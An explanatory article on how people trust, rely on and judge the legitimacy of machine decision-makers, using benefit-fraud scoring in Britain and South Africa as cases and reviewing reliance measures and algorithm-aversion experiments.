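# How people respond to machine decision-makers

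## The basic ideas of reliance, trust and legitimacy

A machine decision-maker is a computer program or robot whose output settles a matter, either outright or unless someone intervenes. A decision aid only advises a person, who makes the final choice. Researchers in psychology, robotics and human-computer interaction study whether people act on the output of either kind of system, whether they still do so when it is wrong, and how fair they think the result is. Much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits and factory control rooms, but the same questions now arise in courts, hospitals and welfare offices. For example, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the US states of Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI software that flags possible problems in food-assistance cases.

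### A benefits claim scored by software

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system that illustrates most of the field's distinctions. People who make a new claim for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until their first regular payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025. Before it pays, a machine-learning model scores requests for the risk of fraud. According to the department's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a request that the model rates as high-risk goes to an official, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines it, while a request that no fraud control picks out goes through automatically. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that officials rejected about 7,000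 of the requests the model had flagged over three years.

The official is the user, the person who receives a machine's output and acts on it. The claimant is the decision subject, the person whom the decision affects. Anyone else with an opinion about the arrangement, such as a taxpayer or a journalist, is a bystander. Much of what psychologists know about the fairness of machines comes from asking bystanders. In *Legal Affiliates’ Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kleanthous and Kasinidou, 2025), for example, law students and young lawyers judged an airline's software that moved a 55-year-old man off an overbooked flight instead of a 35-year-old woman. The respondents were bystanders because none of them stood to lose a seat. The roles can also overlap. A driver who follows a navigation app into a traffic jam is both user and decision subject.

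The British official is an unusual user because the referral comes without a risk score and nobody tells the official that the model produced it. The department also mixes in requests from a randomly chosen control group. It says these measures are meant to prevent human bias. Hiding the score also keeps the official's check partly independent of the model, a benefit the assessment does not spell out. The department counts a referral as correct when the official refuses the payment, so if officials could see the scores and deferred to them, the model would look more accurate the more they deferred. Officials can still be wrong, and when one wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the refusal counts as a success for the model.

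### Advice and decision

For the flagged requests, the model works roughly as a decision aid, though a limited one, because it refers each case to an official without recommending a decision. Software approves the rest. The department maintains that there is "no automated decision making by the model", which describes the refusals more accurately than the approvals.

Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation, which appear in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, range from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything without human input. At level four the computer suggests one action. At level five it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At level seven it acts and then informs the human. The boundary between a decision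 aid and a machine decision-maker falls between levels five and six, because from level six upward the computer can act without a person's approval.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant was well above that line. Rules passed in 2022 treated an automated system's decisions as definitive in many cases, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government records, and any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for somebody else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022. In January 2025 the High Court struck down several of the rules as unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

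Sheridan's levels describe what a person can do, but people may do less. An official at level five who approves every suggestion produces the same decisions as a machine at level ten. So an agency's assurance that a human decides is, in part, a prediction about how its staff will behave. British officials have given several such assurances. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that when the department began testing another model, to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, it again said that staff would make all the decisions. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department denied using AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which does not rule out using AI to refer them for a check.

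### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for how staff deal with automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who set them out in 1997. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, either by failing to monitor it properly or by letting its output bias a decision. The term does not imply bad intent, as it does in debates about criminals and AI. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left running it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so bad reliance is not always the user's fault.

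*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), one of the most cited sources for a definition of trust, describes real cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, however, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

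Disuse often has an understandable cause. Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms, which they trace to a mistake about base rates, meaning how common the thing to be detected is. Suppose one request in a thousand is fraudulent, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of frauds but also goes off for 2 per cent of honest requests. Out of 100,000 requests, the alarm will sound for 99 frauds and 1,998 honest requests. A user who gets about twenty false alarms for every real one will learn to ignore them, and will be right to do so about 95 per cent of the time. The alarm is still useful, because it narrows 100,000 cases to about 2,100, but its designer has set it in a way that leads people to disregard it.

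Recent work on AI mostly uses the terms over-reliance, for following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance, for rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a demanding definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a machine that is right nine times in ten will do well on average, perhaps better than by working alone, but has shown no ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

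### Why trust and reliance come apart

Asking people whether they trust a machine does not establish whether they will follow it, because, as Lee and See explain, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Drawing on the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, they describe how beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow.

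Circumstances often stop people from relying on a machine they trust. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter. Someone who thinks well of the machine but better of their own judgment has a reason not to use it. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A clerk with a long queue and no independent way to check a score can go along with it all day while thinking it rubbish. Agreement with the machine is weak evidence of reliance, because the clerk might have reached the same answer alone, so researchers have devised measures that compare what a person thinks before and after the advice.

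Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and that it guides most when a system is too complex for the user to understand completely. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches the machine's actual performance, which Lee and See call calibration. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is over-trust, which tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse.

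A single overall level of trust can be well calibrated on average and wrong in nearly every particular case. Lee and See therefore add two qualities. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. When resolution is poor, a machine can get much better or worse and the user's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. The British fraud model shows why this matters. Compared with claimants aged 35 to 44, it flagged people under 35 more often, and officials refused a larger share of those flagged requests. It also flagged older groups more often, but officials refused a smaller share of their flagged requests. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for the older groups, and promised to retrain it. An official who knew about the scores would need to trust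 them more for a claimant of 25 than for one of 60. The department's headline figure, that the model finds risky requests about three times as well as random selection does, would not help the official make that distinction.

People also trust machines for different reasons. Lee and See name performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why somebody built it). They argue that trust based on only one of these is fragile, while trust based on several can survive a disappointment. For example, a user who trusts a machine only because its results have been good has little reason to keep trusting it after the first bad one.

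### Legitimacy in two senses

Trust in this sense concerns help with one's own goals. It applies better to the official than to the claimant, because the fraud model exists to protect the department's money. A claimant might well consider the model accurate and still question its legitimacy, meaning its right to decide, on the grounds that software should play no part in determining who gets an advance.

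Legitimacy has two meanings, which researchers studying machines easily confuse. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that they should obey it. Surveys can measure this belief. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker really is entitled to decide, which is a question for law and political philosophy that surveys can't settle. People may fully accept an impostor as a judge though he has no right to sentence anybody, and they may despise a properly constituted court. The South African ruling concerned constitutional rights to equality and social security, so the rules would have been no more constitutional if most applicants had told a pollster they were content with the software. Legality is only part of normative legitimacy, since a law can itself be unjust. Philosophers also disagree about whether public acceptance can contribute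 to a real right to decide.

Psychologists have a well-developed account of where perceived legitimacy comes from. It centres on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its outcome. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed criteria for it in 1980, which Kleanthous and Kasinidou summarise as consistency, impartiality, accuracy, ethical conduct and the chance to appeal, often called correctability. Tom Tyler, also a psychologist, linked judgments of procedural justice to obedience. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) he interviewed Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and interviewed many of them again a year later. Those who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and legitimacy explained reported compliance better than fear of punishment did. People's view of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they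 thought the authorities had used fair procedures. Tyler relied on people's own reports of their conduct, and a survey of this kind cannot rule out that law-abiding people simply think better of the police.

It is unclear what this account predicts for machines. Software applies the same rule to every case, so it should do well on consistency. The British record on impartiality is mixed. The model flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, though officials were no more likely to refuse them once flagged, and the department lacked the data to test any legally protected characteristic except age. A claimant refused by an official can at least apply again, and the refusal does not decide the Universal Credit claim itself. In South Africa, applicants could appeal only online. People also have to know about a procedure before they can judge it. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project,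 a British legal charity, told Trendall that people should know when an automated tool plays a part in decisions about them, because otherwise they cannot exercise their rights.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argued in *An integrative framework* that the effect of a fair procedure on people's reactions depends on how favourable the outcome is, and that the effect of the outcome depends on how fair the procedure is. A claimant who is paid and one who is refused may therefore react quite differently to the same process, while a bystander has no outcome to react to.

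### Rejection and deference

People appear both to reject machines and to defer to them. Kleanthous and Kasinidou report that the public generally sees decisions by algorithms as less fair than decisions by humans, though they note that the studies do not all agree. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for people's preference for human judgment even when an algorithm is at least as good, and automation bias for the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including correct evidence. Raees and Papangelis list both among the causes of poor reliance. The conflict predates modern AI. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues observed that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

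Some of the conflict may be only apparent. A survey respondent who wants a human to decide is expressing an attitude, while an official who passes a wrong referral without checking it is taking an action, and they are different people in different roles. The conflict is harder to explain when the same person, in the same role, says that the machine should not decide and then follows its output.

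## How researchers measure reliance

Because agreement with a machine is weak evidence of reliance, most researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's.

### The judge-advisor design

The psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system in the 1990s to study how people take advice from one another. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* describes a judge who has to make a judgment after hearing from an advisor, usually someone the judge doesn't know and can't see. Researchers later replaced the advisor with AI, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge in such studies to around 2020.

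A trial has three steps, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Participants first read a profile of a person, chose one of two predictions about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Then they saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. Researchers attribute the difference between the two predictions to the advice, although some people might change their minds on a second look without advice.

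The alternative is to show the case and the advice together and record only the final answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this concurrent design because many real decisions do not begin with an independent human judgment, and because people who commit to a first guess may cling to it. The British officials who check Universal Credit advances record no first answer either, so nobody can work out how often a referral changes their minds. Asking for a first answer also makes people think about the case before they see the advice, so the judge-advisor design may reduce the over-reliance it is supposed to measure.

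It is not clear how much it matters whether people see a machine's advice before or after making their own judgement. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the machine's prediction along with the case, others only after making their own, and there was no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found that the best attainable score differed between the two groups. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't establish that both groups used the advice equally well.

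### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers measure how far it moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an official estimates a claimant's monthly earnings at £1,000, a machine estimates £1,500, and the official settles on £1,150. The official has moved £150 of the £500 towards the machine's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted the advice in full. The measure is well established. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 independent samples. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the measure in *Algorithm appreciation* to compare advice from algorithms with advice from people.

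*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that judge-advisor studies typically find a mean reliance of about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, so people usually favour their own opinion. But the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick observed that the mean can mislead. Ten people will average 0.3 if each moves three-tenths of the way towards the advice, or if three adopt it completely and seven ignore it. A designer worried about blind obedience would want to know which had happened.

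The formula is also undefined when the advice matches the first answer, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Someone who starts at 100, hears 101 and settles on 103 gets a weight of 3. A person who fully adopts the advice gets the same score whether the advice is right or wrong.

### A hundred cases with two options

Many decisions have only two possible answers, such as honest or fraudulent. For these decisions, researchers count how often people switch answers. Suppose a person and a machine each judge 100 requests. Both are right in 58 cases, only the person is right in 12, only the machine is right in 22, and both are wrong in 8. Working alone, the person would get 70 right and the machine 80. With two options, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 34 cases.

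Now the person sees the machine's answers and may revise their own. Assume the person never changes an answer that matches the machine's. In the 22 cases where only the machine is right, the person switches 15 times. In the 12 where only the person is right, the person keeps the right answer 5 times and switches 7 times. The person ends up with 58 + 15 + 5 = 78 right answers.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out the usual measures. Two of them, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

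| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the machine's, out of all answers | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the machine's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers, out of all initial disagreements | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| RAIR | Switches to the machine's answer, out of cases where the person began wrong and the machine was right | 15 of 22 (68%) |
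| RSR | Refusals to switch, out of cases where the person began right and the machine was wrong | 5 of 12 (42%) |

An agreement rate of 88 per cent doesn't show whether the person used the machine's advice well. In 66 of those 88 cases the person agreed with the machine before seeing its advice, and the rate doesn't measure whether the person was right to switch in the other 22. Someone who could tell perfectly when the machine was right would switch in the 22 disagreements where it was right, keep their own answer in the 12 where it was wrong, and get 92 cases right overall. Someone who switched in all 12 of the wrong cases and only 10 of the 22 right ones would get 68 right. Both people would have the same 88 per cent agreement and the same switch fraction of 65 per cent. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point with ten cases. If a machine is right in seven and the person follows it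 in seven, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent.

The person in the example has little ability to tell good advice from bad. Switching to the machine's answer in 22 of the 34 disagreements, chosen at random, would give an expected score of about 76.5, so the person's judgment about when to switch added only 1.5 points. Always following the machine would have given 80.

### Three ways to classify an answer

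A person's first answer, the machine's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three ways of classifying them. The traditional view uses only the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, covers only cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed. The dominance view, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, classifies all eight by whether the outcome was good or bad.

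| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 7 |
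| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 58 |

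The views differ most over the eight cases in which the person and the machine were both wrong from the start. The traditional view counts these as over-reliance, though the machine changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out, arguing that it matters ethically whether an AI led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. The dominance view counts even some people who rightly changed their minds as over-reliant, so two papers that report over-reliance may be reporting different things.

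Papers also divide by different totals. The person in the example accepted 15 of the machine's 20 wrong answers, which on the traditional view is an over-reliance rate of 75 per cent. If only the cases where the person began with the right answer count, the rate is 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the same seven cases by all 34 disagreements, which yields 21 per cent. Under-reliance varies in the same way. The person rejected right advice seven times, which is 9 per cent of all the right advice, 32 per cent of the cases where only the machine was right, or 21 per cent of the disagreements.

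Cabitza and colleagues summarise the machine's influence with two odds ratios instead of percentages. The first compares the odds of wrongly sticking to a first answer with the odds of rightly abandoning it, and is 0.43 in the example. The second compares the odds of wrongly giving way with the odds of rightly holding firm, and is 1.43. A ratio below 1 means that the machine's influence was good on balance in the cases it covers, and a ratio above 1 means that it was bad. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that these ratios measure the same effects as RAIR and RSR. They chose the percentages because percentages are easier to interpret.

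### Discernment and stubbornness

RAIR and RSR have to be read together, because a person can score 100 per cent on either one without telling good advice from bad. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero, and someone who never switches has the reverse. If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the two measures add up to 100 per cent. A higher total, such as the 110 per cent in the example, means they switch more often when the advice is right.

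Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easy it is to misread one of the figures alone. They asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake ones, and chose the reviews so that the machine, normally right 86 per cent of the time, was right on only half of them. Among people who saw the machine's answer without an explanation, RSR was 72 per cent, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But these participants accepted right advice only 30 per cent of the time (their RAIR), hardly more than the 28 per cent of the time they gave way to wrong advice, so they were reluctant to switch whether or not they should have. When the machine also highlighted the words behind its answer, participants gave way to wrong advice 31 per cent of the time and accepted right advice 39 per cent of the time, which shows a little discernment.

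Casolin and colleagues got a better result with photographs of birds. Their 274 participants named the species in 12 pictures with help from a machine that identified 7 of them correctly. When the machine gave no explanations, the average RAIR was 41 per cent and the average RSR 89 per cent. The participants' accuracy rose from 60 to 67 per cent, above the machine's 58. They had a reference picture of each species, which may have helped them to check the advice, while somebody reading a hotel review has nothing comparable.

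*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats reliance as a signal-detection problem, in which the person tries to detect correct advice. RAIR is then the hit rate, and 100 per cent minus RSR is the false-alarm rate. The model distinguishes between people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and their general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. Final accuracy is the share of cases where both person and machine are right, plus RSR times the share where only the person is right, plus RAIR times the share where only the machine is right. When the machine is more accurate than the person, a greater tendency to accept its advice improves final accuracy even if the person is no better at judging that advice, so a rise in accuracy does not prove that people have learned to spot the machine's mistakes.

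Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it can lead to contradictory diagnoses. The person in the example finished with 78 right answers when the machine alone would have got 80, which suggests that the person should have followed it more. Yet 15 of the person's 22 errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests following it less. They resolve this by dividing the lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The person sided with the machine in 22 disagreements, the same number in which it was right, so there was no reliance loss and the whole gap between 78 and 92 was discrimination loss.

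Their reanalysis of an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which used multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test, found much the same pattern. Participants followed the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions. A designer who responded to the over-reliance by trying to reduce people's trust in the AI would have been addressing the smaller problem.

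The figure of 92 applies only if a person could tell from the available information which answer was right. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If all the machine's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever was more accurate on average, the person or the machine, and nobody could expect to beat 80. Judging by hindsight can also be unfair. If a person is torn between two answers and sensibly follows a machine that is usually right, the standard measures still record over-reliance when the machine is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and weigh each error by its expected loss.

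Schemmer and colleagues calculated RAIR by pooling every case from every participant. Casolin and colleagues point out that this gives more influence to people who make more initial mistakes. Suppose one person begins wrong once and rejects right advice, while another begins wrong once and accepts it. The pooled RAIR is 50 per cent. If the second person instead begins wrong twice and accepts right advice both times, it rises to 67 per cent, although neither person has become more or less willing to accept advice. Casolin and colleagues instead calculated a score for each participant and averaged the scores. For participants who never disagreed with the machine, the formula divides zero by zero, so they assigned a score of 50 per cent.

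When a task has more than two options, a person and a machine can disagree and both be wrong. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which also uses RAIR and RSR, lay people chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. Someone who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another raises the switch fraction but affects neither RAIR nor RSR.

### Who takes part in the experiments

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, most published between 2023 and 2025, that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Twenty used the two-step design and four used the concurrent one, and some used both.

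Most of the studies also asked participants to rate things such as the system's usefulness, their trust in it and their confidence. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. For instance, people may express great trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online for small payments. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Participants did tasks such as identifying birds and leaves, judging hotel reviews and solving mazes, and in nearly half of the studies the tasks were unrelated to their expertise. The results are good evidence about how people with little at stake treat advice on an unfamiliar problem, but much weaker evidence about radiologists or benefits officials, who know the work, see the same system every day and may have to answer for a mistake.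 Most of the studies also measured one-off interactions, so they could not show whether people learn where a machine tends to fail.

According to a table in the review, measures that made people think harder helped, as did second opinions and explanations laid out as logical deductions. Harder tasks, a poor first impression of the system, self-assessment and domain knowledge had a negative influence. Explanations based on examples or highlighted features had no effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty.

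The table is only a rough guide. It mixes remedies a designer could adopt with circumstances a designer may be unable to change, such as the difficulty of the task. Most entries rest on one or two studies, and the studies do not all measure reliance in the same way. The table lists highlighted features under "no effect", based on two studies. However, Schemmer and colleagues, whose experiment is also among the 22, found that highlighting raised RAIR from 30 to 39 per cent.

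All these measures except weight of advice, agreement and switching need a known right answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) could apply relative reliance to advice from large language models partly because it used law-school admission questions, which have an answer key. Much of what people ask such models to write has no single correct version, and Raees and Papangelis count this among the field's largest gaps. Government offices have a similar problem. DWP treats its officials' own refusals as the right answers, so nobody can calculate the officials' RAIR or RSR from its figures.

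## Experiments that compare a machine's advice with a person's

Claims of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are about whether people are moved more by a person or by a machine giving the same advice. Weight of advice and the switching measures show only how far the machine moves them. To make the comparison, researchers either ask people to choose between a machine and a person, or give one group a machine's advice and another group a person's. The best-known papers of each kind seem to contradict each other. People abandoned a statistical model for a less accurate human when they had to choose, but the paper that compared groups found that they gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

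### Betting on a statistical model

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas did better than human experts. Many people still preferred human forecasters, and there was little evidence about why. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, proposed that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. For example, a driver will usually forgive their own choice of a bad detour, but may stop using a satnav that made the same choice.

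In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a Master of Business Administration (MBA) course. They read information about real past applicants, including test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, peers' respect and later career success. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same information.

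Participants were first randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true answers. A third made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then moved on to forecasts for ten more applicants, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

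The model was more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and theirs by about 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between people who had seen both the model and themselves perform and people who had not seen the model perform. People who saw only their own mistakes did not become significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

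Dietvorst and colleagues then had online participants rank US states by the number of airline passengers who departed from them, a task on which the model made about half as much error as people did. The gap was smaller, at roughly 13 points in one experiment and 15 in a replication with over 1,000 people. Another experiment used the MBA applicants again, but participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier, and the gap was about 24 points. Across all the experiments, 83 per cent of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Among those people, the effect remained statistically significant in three experiments but not in the smaller of the two airline ones.

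Participants' loss of confidence was partly justified. In the first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked them how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the true value, and the bonuses show how often each did.

| Forecasts within five percentiles | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen neither perform | 47% | 37% |
| Expected by people who had seen both perform | 37% | 32% |
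| Actual | 18% | 14% |

People began with far too high an opinion of the model, and experience made their opinion more realistic. That change does not explain why most people who had seen both forecasters bet on the human, since they still expected the model to hit the target slightly more often than they would. Across the experiments, most participants who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. The researchers also considered whether people choose humans in the hope of a perfect forecast, but participants thought the model was more likely to produce one.

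Participants gave these estimates after making their choice, so they may have been justifying it. Choosing their own forecasts cost them only 40 cents on average, so some may have done so simply because they enjoyed making predictions. But enjoyment can't explain why seeing the model err also made people more likely to choose a stranger's forecasts over the model's.

### A small amount of control

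Dietvorst and colleagues next looked for a way to get people to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), participants predicted students' scores on a standardised mathematics test. They were told beforehand that the model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and chose between those forecasts and their own.

When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, about a third chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, about three-quarters did. In a second experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was two percentiles as when it was ten. Participants apparently wanted some say in the forecast and cared little how much. Those who could make changes also performed better, because more of them used the model and the limit restricted how much error they could add.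 With a two-percentile limit, for example, they could add at most two percentiles to a forecast's error.

In a third experiment, people who had been free to modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again. Allowing changes is therefore an easy way for a designer to get people to accept a good model. It would presumably work as well for a bad one, since participants responded to having control, not to whether their corrections improved the forecasts. An official who can adjust a score slightly may feel responsible for a decision that the model has mostly made.

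### One piece of advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only the description of its source. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate, and guessed again. The estimate was an average of earlier participants' guesses. Some people read that it came from those participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from their guesses, so both descriptions were true. The mean weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the estimate, was 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithmic one.

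The pattern appeared again when people forecast how high songwould rise in the charts and how attractive one person would find another. It held whether participants saw advice from one source or both. Logg and colleagues asked other academics to guess the outcome of their experiment, and the academics predicted the opposite.

Because the advice was identical, its quality cannot explain the difference. But labelling advice as a machine's can also lower people's opinion of it. In an experiment from *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), everyone read advice written by ChatGPT, but some believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew the true source rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it. These participants were evaluating a piece of writing, and a reader can reasonably care whether written advice is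 authentic. Authenticity has little bearing on the task Logg and colleagues gave their participants, which was to revise a numerical estimate of a stranger's weight.

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026) describes two experiments in which people received sometimes conflicting advice from several humans and AI systems. When all the advisers were equally reliable, human advice had more influence. When the advisers' accuracy varied and participants could see how accurate each was, the preference for humans disappeared.

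### Seen errors and the rival judgment

Dietvorst and colleagues and Logg and colleagues both found that people think well of an algorithm they have not yet seen fail, which resolves part of the conflict between their results. Logg and colleagues' participants got a number from an algorithm and never learned how wrong it was. The closest equivalent in Dietvorst and colleagues' work is the group that skipped the practice stage, who were also more confident in the model than in human forecasts. In the larger airline experiment, they rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 out of 5 and their confidence in themselves at 2.92.

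How people respond after a machine's advice fails is less settled, but evidence from other tasks points the same way. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people and real payments. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. This preference weakened when participants saw how the investments performed along the way. The paper attributes this to outcomes distracting people from the quality of the recommendation, which is plausible because sound investment advice can lose money in a bad month. ChatGPT and the professional gave different recommendations, so unlike in Logg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage may have come from what it recommended.

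The papers also differed in what they compared the machine with. In most of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who chose the model gave up their own judgment. In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the alternative was another person's judgment, and participants could blend the advice with their own view. A person who moves 45 per cent of the way towards an algorithm's estimate counts as appreciating algorithms if people who hear the same advice from a human move 30 per cent. But that person still puts slightly more weight on their own first answer and might well keep it if forced to pick one or the other, which a choice experiment would record as rejecting the algorithm.

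Logg and colleagues tested whether people's willingness to choose an algorithm's estimate depends on whose estimate is the alternative. Nearly nine in ten participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while about two-thirds chose it over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were readier to bet on a model against a stranger than against themselves, though this evidence is weaker because it compares two separate experiments. They suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. When an office introduces a model to check its staff's judgments, it asks them to compare the model with themselves, which is the comparison in which people were less willing to choose the algorithm.

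### Experts

Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who make forecasts as part of their work relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did. The professionals changed their first answers only slightly, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, and this made them less accurate. This looks more like confidence in their own expertise than a dislike of machines. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen had similarly found in 1986 that people who knew more about a subject used a statistical rule less and did worse as a result.

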